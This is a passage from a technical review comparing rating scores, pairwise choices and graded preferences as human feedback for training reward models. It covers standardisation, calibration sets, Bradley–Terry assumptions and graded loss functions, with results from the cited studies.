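The pattern fits the theory. Training on amounts barely changed how many pairs the model got right, but the model did better on the pairs people cared about and worse on style. The sizes of these effects are much less certain. When Whitfill and Slocum loosened the setting that keeps a model close to its starting point, the first row became 50.0% against 65.0%. When they tightened it, both figures fell to 34.0%. Training on amounts still did better on the weighted measure each time.

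They also found that training on amounts reduced the squared error in predicting new amounts by 55.9%, and took this as evidence that the amounts contain real information. This is weak evidence, because only this method trained the model to minimise squared error on amounts. The method would have had an advantage even if the amounts were mostly noise, since the model would have learned to predict values near the average.

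### Standardising each rater's scores

The other half of the case is that researchers can correct scores. The usual correction is standardisation:

standardised score = (score − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

A rater with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10 scores a response 70, which becomes (70 − 60)/10 = 1. Another rater, with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 5, scores a response 85, which becomes (85 − 80)/5 = 1. Each score is one standard deviation above that rater's mean, so standardisation treats the two responses as equal despite the raw difference of 15 points.

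One advantage of comparisons is that a rater's severity doesn't affect them. But raters who compare responses can have other habits, such as declaring a tie whenever the decision is difficult, and these are harder to correct for than severity.

### Scores and choices tested on translations

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) compared scores with choices at every step from the rating to the trained system. The study is small and predates today's language models, so its value is now mostly historical. But unlike Nvidia's later comparison, it used separate groups of raters for the two formats, so no rater's scores could influence their choices.

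The researchers collected ratings of 800 English translations of German sentences from TED talks. The translations formed 400 pairs, each with one from a general system and one from a system adapted to TED talks. The researchers picked pairs that were similar in length but different in quality. Sixteen university students scored the translations one at a time from 1 to 5. Another fourteen saw them in pairs and chose one or said they had no preference. To check whether raters agreed with themselves, the researchers repeated 200 translations for the first group and 100 pairs for the second.

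Researchers measured agreement in ratings of translations with Krippendorff's alpha, then tried two filters. One kept only raters who were consistent with themselves, and the other removed the translations that raters disagreed about most.

| Ratings | Agreement between raters | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Standardised scores | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Choices | 0.24 | 0.51 |
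| Standardised scores, 8 most consistent raters | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Choices, 5 most consistent raters | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Standardised scores, disputed items removed | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Choices, disputed items removed | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Before any correction, the two formats were about equally reliable, and both were far below the usual minimum of 0.67. Standardisation improved reliability by a statistically significant amount. Raters were more consistent with themselves when they made choices, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.16). They also found choosing slightly easier, rating it 5.7 on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy), against 4.8 for scoring.

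Keeping only consistent raters improved the reliability of scores more, while removing disputed translations improved the reliability of choices more. In their 2020 overview, Kreutzer and colleagues cite reliability figures of 0.51 for scores and 0.39 for choices as evidence that choices are not easier to make reliably. But those figures come from half of the scorers and about a third of the choosers, selected with different cut-offs. The unfiltered results are a fairer comparison, and in them neither method is clearly more reliable.

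Kreutzer and colleagues next trained a reward model on each kind of rating, using regression for the scores and Bradley–Terry for the choices. Because they had so few human ratings, they added 90,000 translations with automatic scores. They then tested how each model's rewards for new translations correlated with the number of edits needed to turn each translation into a human reference. Translations that need more edits should get lower rewards, so a more negative correlation is better. The correlation was −0.22 for the model trained on scores and −0.13 for the one trained on choices.

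The researchers connect this advantage to the higher reliability of standardised scores, but their own control experiment suggests another cause. When they replaced the human ratings with automatic ones, the correlations were −0.26 and −0.13. Choices did just as badly without human inconsistency, so the weakness probably came from how little the model could learn from so few comparisons.

Finally, they used the reward models to improve a translation system. It started at 27.0 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The reward model trained on scores raised this to 28.1, and the one trained on choices to 27.8. Training directly on the human scores, without a reward model, reached only 27.5. Using only the most consistent raters' scores nearly doubled agreement between raters, but the best result stayed at 28.1.

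A gain of more than 1 point from 800 rated translations was notable because a much larger set of ratings had just failed to improve a translation system. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used 148,000 star ratings from eBay customers for Spanish translations of 69,412 product titles. The system scored 28.38 BLEU before training on the ratings and 28.19 afterwards. It also scored 28.19 when the ratings were randomly shuffled among the translations, so the real ratings were no more useful than noise.

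Customers had given half of the translated titles five stars. When three bilingual experts rated a sample of 1,000 titles, their average scores had almost no correlation with the customers' (−0.05). One title, for a packet of bean seeds, averaged 1 star from customers and 4.66 from the experts. The website asked customers to rate the translation but didn't explain what the stars meant, and some may have rated the product, its photograph or their purchase instead, which standardising the scores can't correct.

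Careless customers may not be the whole explanation, because the experts had detailed instructions and still barely agreed with one another (kappa of 0.12). Product titles are often strings of keywords, which may be harder to judge than sentences from a talk. The two studies also used different languages and training methods, so we can't tell how much of the later success came from better ratings. The studies do show that a five-point scale can work or fail depending on who uses it and for what.

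### Calibration sets

Raters' averages may differ because they rated different responses, but standardisation treats the whole difference as a matter of scoring habits. Suppose Ana and Ben both score every response accurately. Ana's responses are worth 70, 80 and 90, and Ben's are worth 40, 50 and 60. Standardisation turns each rater's middle score into 0, so an 80 and a 50 become equal. It also puts Ben's best response, worth 60, above Ana's worst, worth 70, although the raw scores ranked them correctly.

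A calibration set prevents this. Every rater scores the same extra responses, and researchers calculate each rater's mean and standard deviation from those scores alone. Suppose the shared responses are worth 40, 60 and 80. Ana and Ben both have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 16.3 on them. Cleo scores everything 15 points too low, so she gives them 25, 45 and 65, which has a mean of 45 and the same standard deviation. Like Ana, she then receives responses worth 70, 80 and 90.

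| Rater | True worth | Score given | Standardised on own responses | Standardised on shared set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 70 | −1.22 | 0.61 |
| Ana | 80 | 80 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Ben | 50 | 50 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Ben | 60 | 60 | 1.22 | 0 |
| Cleo | 80 | 65 | 0 | 1.22 |

With the shared set, Ana's responses are correctly above Ben's, and Cleo's severity disappears.

Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, studied calibration sets from the 2022 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. For six language pairs, each rater scored a shared set of up to 100 sentences on a 0-to-100 slider, in addition to their other work. In the English–Japanese group, one rater never scored a translation below 52, while most of the others gave some scores below 25. All of them judged the same translations, so the difference came from the raters.

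WMT sometimes standardised each batch of sentences separately. Knowles and Lo show that this can turn identical scores from one rater into different values, depending on how good the rest of the batch was. In the worst cases, the rank correlation between a rater's raw and standardised scores fell to 0.76. Using one mean and standard deviation for all of a rater's work would keep that correlation at 1, and calculating them from a calibration set would also remove the effect of some raters receiving better translations than others.

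Calibration takes up a smaller share of the work when each person rates more. The typical English–Chinese rater scored 3,600 other sentences, so a calibration set of 100 was under 3% of the work. The typical English–Japanese rater scored 800 others, so the same set was 11%. Knowles and Lo suggest deliberately choosing shared items that cover a range of quality, because a random set might contain no bad translations and so show little about how raters score them.

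Even a perfect calibration set can't make raters agree about which translations are better. The typical correlation between two English–Japanese raters was 0.27. Standardising each rater's scores would not change this correlation, because it only shifts and rescales the scores.

### Distortions that are not linear

The main objection to standardisation is that a rater's personal distortions may not be linear. A rater might score every response with a factual error below 20 and every other response above 80. Standardisation can move those two clusters or change the distance between them, but it can't restore the differences that the rater removed within each cluster.

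Knowles and Lo found one rater who put nearly all their scores close to three of the slider's tick marks, and another who scored everything from 83 to 87, with a standard deviation of about 0.8. After standardisation, a one-point difference in the second rater's scores becomes about 1.3 standard deviations. On some screens one point is only about six pixels wide, so a small slip of the mouse could look like a large difference in quality.

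Wang and Shah also cite John Langford, who helped run a major machine learning conference in 2012 and found that normalising reviewers' scores was "significantly harmful". This may have been partly because conference reviewers score only a few papers, which makes their means and standard deviations very uncertain. These estimates are more reliable for a rater who scores hundreds of responses, but normalising with them still won't remove a nonlinear distortion in the rater's scores.

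Wang and Shah argue that scores can add information to rankings even if every rater distorts them in an unknown way, as long as each rater always gives a better item a higher score. Critics of scores often conclude instead that researchers should keep only the rankings. Wang and Shah's method guesses which item is better partly at random, favouring the one with the higher score, and favouring it more when the gap is large. The guaranteed advantage can be very small, and picking the item with the higher average score doesn't guarantee any. They developed the method for careful work such as peer review, and exclude quick online tasks where raters' scores may not match their own rankings.

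## The case for plain choices between two responses

Standardisation can't repair a nonlinear distortion, but choices can avoid one. To choose between two responses, a rater only has to know which they find better, and never turns that opinion into a number. Suppose two raters agree about four responses but use a 0-to-100 scale in very different ways:

| Response | Rater 1's score | Rater 2's score |
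|---|---|---|
| W | 35 | 2 |
| X | 50 | 5 |
| Y | 60 | 88 |
| Z | 65 | 99 |

The two raters' scores for X differ by 45 points. Rater 1 leaves a wider gap between W and X than between X and Y, and Rater 2 does the opposite, so shifting and stretching one rater's scores would not make them match the other's. Yet the two raters would choose the same response in all six possible pairs.

Raters who agree about which of two responses is better will make the same choice, even if they use the scoring scale differently. Suppose a rater's opinions of the two responses are a and b, and f is the rule by which the rater turns opinions into scores. If f always gives a higher score to a response the rater likes more, then f(a) > f(b) exactly when a > b, so the choice doesn't depend on the shape of f. Choices also reduce the effect of drift, because the rater applies the same standard to both responses in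 a pair.

The protection covers only the step from opinion to number, so a taste for long or flattering answers still affects choices.

### Speed and accuracy

Asking for choices instead of scores would throw away information if people chose by scoring both items in their heads and comparing the results, because two scores already show which item is higher. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each task, they recruited 100 workers and randomly assigned them either to give every item a number or to pick the higher item in each pair. They then converted the numbers into choices and compared the error rates.

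| Task | Errors, choices | Errors, scores | Median time, choices | Median time, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
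| Relevance of image results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

In every task Shah and colleagues tested, workers were faster and more accurate when they chose between two items than when they scored them. Taglines and image results have no right answer, so for those tasks the error rate is how often workers disagreed. The advantage of choices was smallest for taglines, the task most like judging a model's writing. Rounding may explain part of the difference in the other tasks, because rounded scores can be equal and the study counted two equal scores as half an error. By contrast, Kreutzer and colleagues found that translation raters were about equally reliable in both formats.

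A more accurate choice can still be less informative than a score. When Shah and colleagues used judgements from five workers to estimate the actual values, choices gave about half the squared error of scores for distances (0.168 against 0.330), but slightly more for spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350). They also proved that the better format depends on how noisy each format is and how widely the items vary, and not on the number of items or judgements. The proof leaves a wide range of cases undecided, because it guarantees an advantage for choices only if the noise variance of scores is more than 80 times that of choices. They advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers.

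### A proof that choices learn faster

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, compared how quickly a system can learn to pick the best response from scores and from choices. They treat a score as a distorted and noisy version of the response's true reward r. The distortion can take many forms, provided that better responses get higher scores on average. Their main example, for rewards between 0 and 1, is

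score = r² + r² × ε|ε|

where ε is a normally distributed random number. The random part averages zero, so responses worth 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 get average scores of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81. The order survives, but the scores of poor responses bunch together. For choices, Ji and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model with the true rewards and no distortion.

They measure the shortfall, which is the true reward the system loses by not always picking the best response. After n judgements, the bounds for this example are roughly:

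| Judgements | Responses covered | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Some, including the best | May never shrink, however large n is |
| Scores | All, equally often | At least proportional to 1/n^(1/4) |
| Scores, with the noise distribution known | Some, including the best | At most proportional to 1/n^(1/4) |
| Undistorted choices | Enough to place the best | At most proportional to 1/√n |

Collecting 16 times as many judgements cuts the bound to a quarter of its size for choices but only to half for scores. The worst case, in the first row, arises because extreme scores are more common than the learning algorithm allows for, so a bad response with only a few ratings can look like the best one.

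The slower rate comes from the bunching. Suppose two responses are worth 0 and 0.1, but bunching puts their average scores at 0 and 0.01. To tell them apart, the learner must estimate each average to within about 0.01 instead of 0.1. If single scores have a standard deviation of 1, that takes about 10,000 scores for each response instead of 100. This explanation assumes that scores are equally noisy across the scale. In Ji and colleagues' formula, the noise also shrinks for poor responses, which should make them easier to separate, so it is doubtful that the exact rate applies to real raters.

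The bound for choices also has a weakness, a multiplier that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of prompt–response combinations. With 100 combinations and rewards of up to 1, the multiplier is about 22,000. The result shows how fast the error bound falls as data accumulate, but it is little help in estimating how many choices a developer needs.

The advantage depends on assuming that raters distort their scores but not their choices. Ji and colleagues also analysed raters whose choices follow the distorted rewards. If two responses are worth 0.1 and 0.3, the undistorted gap is 0.2 and raters pick the better one 55% of the time. Squaring the rewards reduces the gap to 0.08 and the share to 52%. The distortion doesn't reverse the order, but it makes the better response harder to identify. A distortion leaves choices unaffected only if it enters when raters turn an opinion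 they have already formed into a number.

When scores and choices are equally distorted, choices lose their advantage. For one prompt with two responses, Ji and colleagues prove that the number of scores needed is less than 0.25σ² times the number of choices needed, where σ² describes the noise in the scores. If scores on a 0-to-1 scale have a standard deviation of 0.2, then σ² is 0.04, and more than 100 times as many choices as scores are needed. This comparison is unfavorable to choices because they are extremely noisy in the model, where even a perfect response would beat a worthless one only 73% of the time.

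Ji and colleagues conclude that choices probably work well in practice because people make them with less bias and noise. This is a reasonable inference from the success of choices, but their proof can't confirm it.

### How frequencies reveal size

Repeated choices can show how much better one response is than another. Turning the Bradley–Terry formula around gives

reward gap = ln(share choosing A / share choosing B)

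If raters choose response A 60% of the time, the implied quality gap is 0.41 in log-odds. The gap rises to 1.10 at 75%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. The method works only if raters are inconsistent, because small errors of judgement often reverse the choice when two responses are close in quality but rarely when they are far apart.

The gap is therefore measured in units of noise, and it is accurate only if the noise is the same for every pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that leads to the formula: every response has a fixed true value, each rater adds a personal error to it, and the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution with the same spread for every pair. If a pair of technical answers is so hard to judge that the spread doubles, a true gap of 2 produces a 73%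 majority, and the formula gives a gap of 1.

With one label per pair, the share choosing A is either 0% or 100%, so the formula gives an infinite gap. In a typical reward-model dataset, each response appears in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, where 130 language models had taken part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model.

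Reward models therefore rely on patterns across similar pairs. If raters chose the more concise answer in 75 of 100 different pairs, the model can learn to score concise answers about 1.1 higher, other things being equal. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can recover the true gaps in reward this way if it has enough comparisons and if similar responses have similar rewards. A model can learn little about a quality that appears in only a few pairs.

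A reward model's accuracy also depends on which pairs it is trained on. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions. Training on UltraFeedback gave 82.2% accuracy, while training on two safety datasets gave 74.0% and 74.8%. The safety datasets had large gaps in reward between paired responses, but their comparisons covered fewer of the differences that mattered in the test. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so these figures don't measure agreement with people.

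### What a 75% majority can mean

Even thousands of choices on the same pair may not reveal how strongly people feel. If 75% choose A, everyone may mildly prefer it, or three quarters may strongly prefer it while one quarter strongly oppose it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous choices can't distinguish such cases. They add the possibility that some people have no preference and guess. Applying their model to a 75% majority gives:

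| Raters | Share choosing A | Different raters disagree | Same rater changes their answer | Say "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans towards A and picks it three times in four | 75% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Three quarters always pick A, one quarter always pick B | 75% | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Half always pick A, half have no preference and guess | 75% | 37.5% | 25% | 50% |

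The Bradley–Terry gap is 1.10 in all three cases. Asking the same raters again would distinguish the cases, as long as the raters don't answer from memory.

The difference matters when the minority cares more. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well-off. Most users slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, but poorer students badly need to know about it. Suppose that mentioning the grant makes an answer worse by 1 unit for 80% of users and better by 20 units for the other 20%. The average effect is a gain of 3.2 units, but 80% of choices go against mentioning the grant, so the reward model learns to score the answer that omits it 1.39 higher. Regression on scores would get the direction right if raters scored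 honestly and used a common unit.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry training on pooled choices ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting measure equal to the average chance that a response beats another. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that the match is exact only with unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward model. The Borda ranking agrees with average benefit if people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every response. It can go wrong when some responses, such as those that mention the grant, divide people more than others.

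Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this can reduce the average benefit. They assume that each person makes one comparison, following a Bradley–Terry model with their own rewards. If people pick a perfect response over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, then for any training method there is some population for which it achieves only about 40% of the best possible average benefit. This is a worst case, and the loss would be far smaller for raters with similar preferences.

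### When the Bradley–Terry model is false

Bradley–Terry also assumes that reward gaps add up. Suppose raters choose A over B, B over C, and A over C, each 75% of the time. The first two results each imply a gap of 1.10, so A's reward should be 2.20 above C's. Raters would then choose A over C 90% of the time, not 75%, so no set of rewards fits all three results.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then finds the closest fit, meaning the one that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Pairs that appear more often get more weight. If the three pairs above are equally common, the closest fit wrongly predicts 68% for A over B and for B over C, and 82% for A over C. If the dataset never compares A with C, the model gets the other two pairs right and predicts 90% for A over C. The rewards therefore depend on which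 pairs the developer collected as well as on what raters think.

More data won't remove the error that arises when people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues trained models on choices that followed Bradley–Terry and on choices that didn't, with the same Bradley–Terry model as the closest fit to both. After 131,072 comparisons, the predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the choices followed Bradley–Terry and 6.6 when they didn't.

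Pukdee and colleagues also note that choices fit the Bradley–Terry model if the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are statistically independent. A developer who creates the better response by editing the worse one breaks that condition, and may get data that the model can't fit.

### Near-ties, forced choices and order

Raters make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. Sun and colleagues work through an example in which one language model writes both responses and their quality follows a normal distribution. Raters label 67.5% of pairs correctly when quality varies little, and 84.3% when the variance is ten times as large. In principle, Bradley–Terry can handle random answers to near-ties, since an even split correctly implies a score gap of 0. But a single label records a near-tie as a win, just as it would a large difference.

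Forcing a choice does more harm if raters don't guess evenly. Suppose raters see no difference in quality between two responses, but 60% pick the longer one because they have to choose. The reward model learns a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, in favour of the longer response. Saravanan and colleagues assume that people without a preference choose each response half the time, and note that uneven guessing would make choices even harder to interpret. A "no preference" option would show how many people are guessing, although some raters may use it to avoid difficult decisions.

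The order of the responses can also affect the choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume it doesn't, but Nvidia's raters chose the second response more often than the first. Suppose response A is better by 1 and coming second is worth an extra 0.5. If A always comes second, its apparent advantage is 1.5. If each response comes second half the time, A wins 82% of comparisons in one order and 62% in the other, an average of 72%. That average implies a gap of 0.94, close to the true value of 1. Random order therefore removes most of the bias but adds some noise.

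### Replies from supporters of choices

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need to measure accurately how much better one response is than another. If a developer generates ten responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, only the order matters, so any reward model that preserves the true order picks the same response. This is a good argument for plain choices when the reward model is used for filtering. It is weaker for reinforcement learning, where larger rewards have more influence on training, and it doesn't help a developer weigh improvements on different prompts.

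Raters could compare responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues find no theoretical reason to compare only responses to the same prompt. They also prove that, under fairly general assumptions, pairs from different prompts differ more in quality on average, so raters should label more of them correctly. The proof assumes that a given difference in quality is equally easy to see in both kinds of pair, but it may be harder to see between a poem and a piece of medical advice than between two poems.

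Developers can also collect extra information without asking for scores. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues could reliably distinguish shared noise, lasting disagreement and lack of preference by adding repeated questions and a "no preference" option. They used 512 ordinary choices for each pair, plus up to 64 repeats and 64 answers with the extra option. That many answers would be affordable for a small sample of pairs, but not for a whole dataset. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes also using the time raters take to choose.

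Siththaranjan and colleagues instead changed the reward model so that it predicts a range of rewards for each response. They tested it on Anthropic data in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. When they trained on the helpfulness data alone, the response itself explained 89% of the variation in predicted reward. The figure was 77% for the harmlessness data alone and 53% for both combined. The drop revealed that the choices followed conflicting standards, even though the training data did not include which standard applied to each pair.

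Giving less weight to strong preferences can also be an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A rater who gives 0 to every response they dislike can lower an average score, but when raters choose between two responses, that rater's choice counts no more than anyone else's. Raters can still have an incentive to misreport which response they prefer, because under a Borda count doing so can sometimes get them a result they like better.

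## The case for asking how much better

When raters choose between two responses, they don't have to score either one, but their choice doesn't show how much better the preferred response is. Supporters of graded preferences want to collect that information without returning to scores, so they propose that raters add a phrase such as "slightly better" or "significantly better" to each choice.

Asking raters how much better one response is keeps most of the protection that simple choices offer, because a rater's severity still cancels out within a pair. But raters can still differ in how they use the scale, though less than with separate scores, because they each decide where "slightly" ends and "significantly" begins. If two raters both feel a difference of 20 points out of 100, one may call it slight and the other significant.

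When raters grade how much better one response is, a single judgement gives some information about the strength of the preference, whereas plain choices reveal it only through their frequencies over many similar pairs. Grades can also show which response is better in a pair that nobody compared. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who strongly prefers A to C but only weakly prefers A to B. These grades imply that B is better than C, which two plain choices of A would not show.

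Grades also partly answer Whitfill and Slocum's objection to choices. A rater can call the safe painkiller dose "significantly better" and the nicer birthday poem "slightly better", so a developer can see which improvement matters more. As with scores, this works only if raters use the same standard for every prompt.

Developers sometimes collect grades but discard most of them before training. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), Meta's raters used four grades for Llama 3, but Meta merged the top two for training and discarded every pair with a lower grade.

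### Turning a grade into a loss

There are four main ways to train on a grade, and all of them build on the Bradley–Terry model. Write g for the reward gap, meaning the preferred response's reward minus the other's, and write the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss as

L(g) = log(1 + e^(−g))

In this example, a rater called one response "significantly better" than the other, but the reward model currently scores it only 1 point higher. The settings below are examples from the literature, except for the thresholds, which are made up.

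| Method | Loss | Setting for this grade | Loss at g = 1 | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | L(g) | none | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Margin | L(g − m) | m = 3 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| Scaled | m × L(g) | m = 3 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Soft label | p × L(g) + (1 − p) × L(−g) | p = 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Learned thresholds | −log(probability of the grade) | thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 | 1.70 | 0.82 |

The push is the rate at which the loss falls as the gap widens. It is a better guide than the loss itself because training follows the slope of the loss. Compared with a plain choice, three of the methods push this pair apart about three times as hard, and the soft label pushes slightly less hard. The methods also differ in what "significantly better" means.

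Meta's researchers tried adding a margin to the loss for Llama 2, set at 0, 1, 2 or 3 for grades from "negligibly better" to "significantly better". With a margin of 3, a 3-point gap between the two responses' scores gives the same loss as a gap of 0 would without the margin, so training keeps pushing the scores well beyond 3 points apart. "Significantly better" then means at least 3 points better, on a scale the developer chose in advance.

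With a margin, the gap between two answers' rewards also no longer reflects how often raters prefer one to the other. If 75 of 100 raters call A significantly better and 25 call B significantly better, plain training settles at a gap of 1.10. Training with a margin of 3 settles at about 3.7, which would normally imply that 98% of raters prefer A. A rater who says "significantly" where others say "slightly" raises the margin from 1 to 3 on every pair they grade. If that rater is the only mathematics specialist, the reward model will exaggerate differences between mathematics answers.

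**Scaled loss.** Wang and colleagues introduced this method in *HelpSteer2-Preference* and likened it to sampling strongly preferred pairs more often. A "much better" rating counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one, but the loss doesn't set a target for the gap between the two responses' scores. If all 100 raters agree, training still pushes the gap wider without limit, and the larger weight only makes it widen faster.

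Extra votes can help when a minority cares more than the majority. In the college admissions example, 80% of choices favored the answer that didn't mention the Pell Grant, giving it a lead of 1.39. If the minority's votes count three times, the split becomes 0.8 to 0.6 and the lead shrinks to 0.29. The lead doesn't reverse because the minority cared 20 times as much, but each of their votes can count at most three times.

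Raters who inflate their grades gain influence under this method. If one of three raters calls everything "much better" and the other two say "slightly better", the first supplies three of the five votes. If that rater prefers long answers, that preference would also count three times.

With **soft labels**, the developer replaces each grade with a probability, such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four grades, and trains the reward model to match it. "Significantly better" then means that 95% of people would choose this response. The loss for that grade is lowest when the gap between the two responses' rewards is ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and training narrows any wider gap. The targets for the lower grades are 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. If a rater inflates a grade from 0.75 to 0.95, the target rises from 1.10 to 2.94, which does real but limited damage.

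**Learned thresholds.** Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that developers choose all these margins, weights and probabilities by hand, with no account of how raters pick a grade. They borrow such an account from ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. The rater feels the reward gap plus some random noise, and reports the grade whose interval contains the result. With thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the same values with a minus sign for the other response,

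P("better") = F(2.5 − g) − F(1.5 − g), where F(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

At a gap of 1, the model assigns a probability of 24% to "slightly better", 20% to "better", 18% to "significantly better", 20% to a tie and 18% to a preference for the other response. The loss for a "significantly better" label is −log 0.18, or 1.70. The loss for a middle grade is lowest when the gap is at the centre of that grade's interval, so a "better" label moves the gap towards 2 from either side.

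Training adjusts the thresholds along with the rewards. If every rater inflates their grades, saying "significantly" at a reward gap of 1.5 instead of 2.5, the top threshold can drop to 1.5 and the rewards can stay unchanged. But Afsharrad and colleagues fit one set of thresholds for all raters. If only one rater inflates, the shared thresholds move a little, and the rewards within that rater's pairs still end up too far apart. Separate thresholds for each rater would fix this, given enough grades from each person.

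P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published a version of this idea in 1967, long before reward models, with one threshold to allow for ties. Liu and colleagues argue against extending it to more grades because developers would have to tune another setting for each new grade. Most of that objection disappears if the thresholds are learned from the data.

It also lets a model lower its loss without improving its predictions, by scaling up its gaps and thresholds together. For example, a pair in the top grade with a gap of 3 and a threshold of 2.5 has a loss of 0.47. Multiplying both numbers by ten cuts the loss to 0.007, but the model's ranking and predicted grade stay the same. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that this scaling always lowers the loss once a model puts every training pair in the right interval. They therefore add a penalty on the squared size of the thresholds. In their experiments,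 the thresholds kept growing without the penalty and stabilized with it.

They also tried a second loss, which adds up a penalty for every threshold that the gap is on the wrong side of. Its value for the example pair would be 3.46. The published formula gives a tie and "slightly better" the same loss, which is probably a notation error.

### Grades and scores on the same responses

Wang and colleagues' raters agreed only moderately when grading how much better one response was than another (a weighted kappa of 0.489), but their grades matched the helpfulness scores. The two responses' scores differed by one point in 58.0% of slight preferences, and by three or four points in 93.4% of strong ones. Because the raters had given the scores first, this isn't independent evidence that people can grade differences well.

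Before training, the researchers averaged the three most similar grades for each pair. They removed 10% of the pairs because even those three grades were too far apart, and 22% of the remainder because the average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. Plain Bradley–Terry training doesn't use ties, but dropping them discards information about the size of the gap.

They then trained Llama 3.1 70B on the remaining grades in three ways, either from scratch or starting from a reward model that they had already trained on the helpfulness scores. These are the results on RewardBench:

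| Training method | From scratch | Starting from the score model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choices | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Scaled loss did best in both columns. When training started from scratch, the margin did no better than ignoring the grades. Wang and colleagues point out that scaled loss, unlike the margin, doesn't require rewards to be any particular distance apart, which may be why it did better. Adding grades with the scaled loss also improved on the score model alone, which had reached 93.0. Extrapolating the change from the score model to the scaled one then raised the result to 94.1.

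The differences are small. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, and if all of them counted equally, a score near 92 would have a standard error of about half a point. The gain from scaling came from safety and the harder chat tasks, while the reasoning score fell from 97.9 to 96.0.

The advantage almost disappeared when Wang and colleagues used the grades to train a language model directly with DPO. On Arena-Hard, the plain, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, each with an uncertainty of about 3 points. These differences are too small to separate the three versions, although Wang and colleagues call scaled DPO the best.

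### How well do learned thresholds work?

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three smaller models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3. Both datasets have seven grades, from −3 to 3, with 0 for a tie. The last column below shows results for their best method, which forces the thresholds for the two responses to mirror each other. The scores are from RewardBench, and the averages are calculated from the published figures.

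| Base model and data | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Learned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer3 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer3 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |
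| Average | 75.4 | 76.8 | 73.8 | 78.5 |

Learned thresholds have the best average but score highest in only three of the six rows. Scaled loss is best in two and the soft label in one. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, learned thresholds are best in four of six, and their average lead over the margin is 1 point. A developer with a new base model couldn't use these results to predict which method would work best.

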